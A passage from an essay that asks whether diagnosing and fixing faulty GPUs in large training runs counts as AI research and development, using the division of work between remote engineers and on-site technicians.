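At first, an engineer who sees this can't tell whether the cause is a bug, bad data, unstable training settings or a faulty chip. To find out, the engineer can repeat the same step on different machines. If the wrong numbers appear again, the cause is probably in the software or data. If they don't, the engineer can go back to the original machines and test half of them at a time. A job of that size uses about 4,000 servers, so twelve rounds of halving would be enough to find the faulty one if the error appeared every time. But errors are often intermittent,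 which helps explain why some of Meta's investigations took days.

All of this is desk work, and it requires a good understanding of how the model trains. The engineer would have done the same things on the first day whether the cause turned out to be a bug or a faulty chip, so diagnosis should count as research in either case. Once the engineer has found the server and removed it from the run, the technician can replace the GPU without understanding how the model trains.

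The division is less clear when diagnosis requires physical work. Suppose the tests point to one GPU, but the fault could also be in the board that holds it. The technician moves the GPU to another server, and the engineer runs the test again. If the error recurs there, the GPU is faulty. This is a small experiment, and the technician carries out part of it. Most people would say that a biology laboratory assistant who moves samples between test tubes is taking part in research.

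The comparison helps only if the GPU is what the researchers want to study. Normally they want to know which part to throw away, so they learn about only one piece of equipment. But researchers might keep the faulty GPU to learn how its errors affect training. If the technician installed it in a test machine for that purpose, she would be assisting with AI research, even though she would plug it in the same way.

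A technician may notice damage that no remote engineer can see, such as a bent pin or a scorched connector, and so do part of the diagnosis herself. If diagnosis counts as AI R&D and replacing parts does not, then her inspection should count as AI R&D. To automate diagnosis completely, a company would then need cameras or robots that could make the same observations.

Diagnosing the fault is a better boundary for AI research and development than working remotely, because what people can do remotely depends on the equipment in the building. Google's optical switches let an engineer change the connections between racks with a software command, while at another company a technician has to move the cables by hand. If someone installed a robot arm that an operator could control from home, replacing a tray would become remote work too, although a person would still be doing it.
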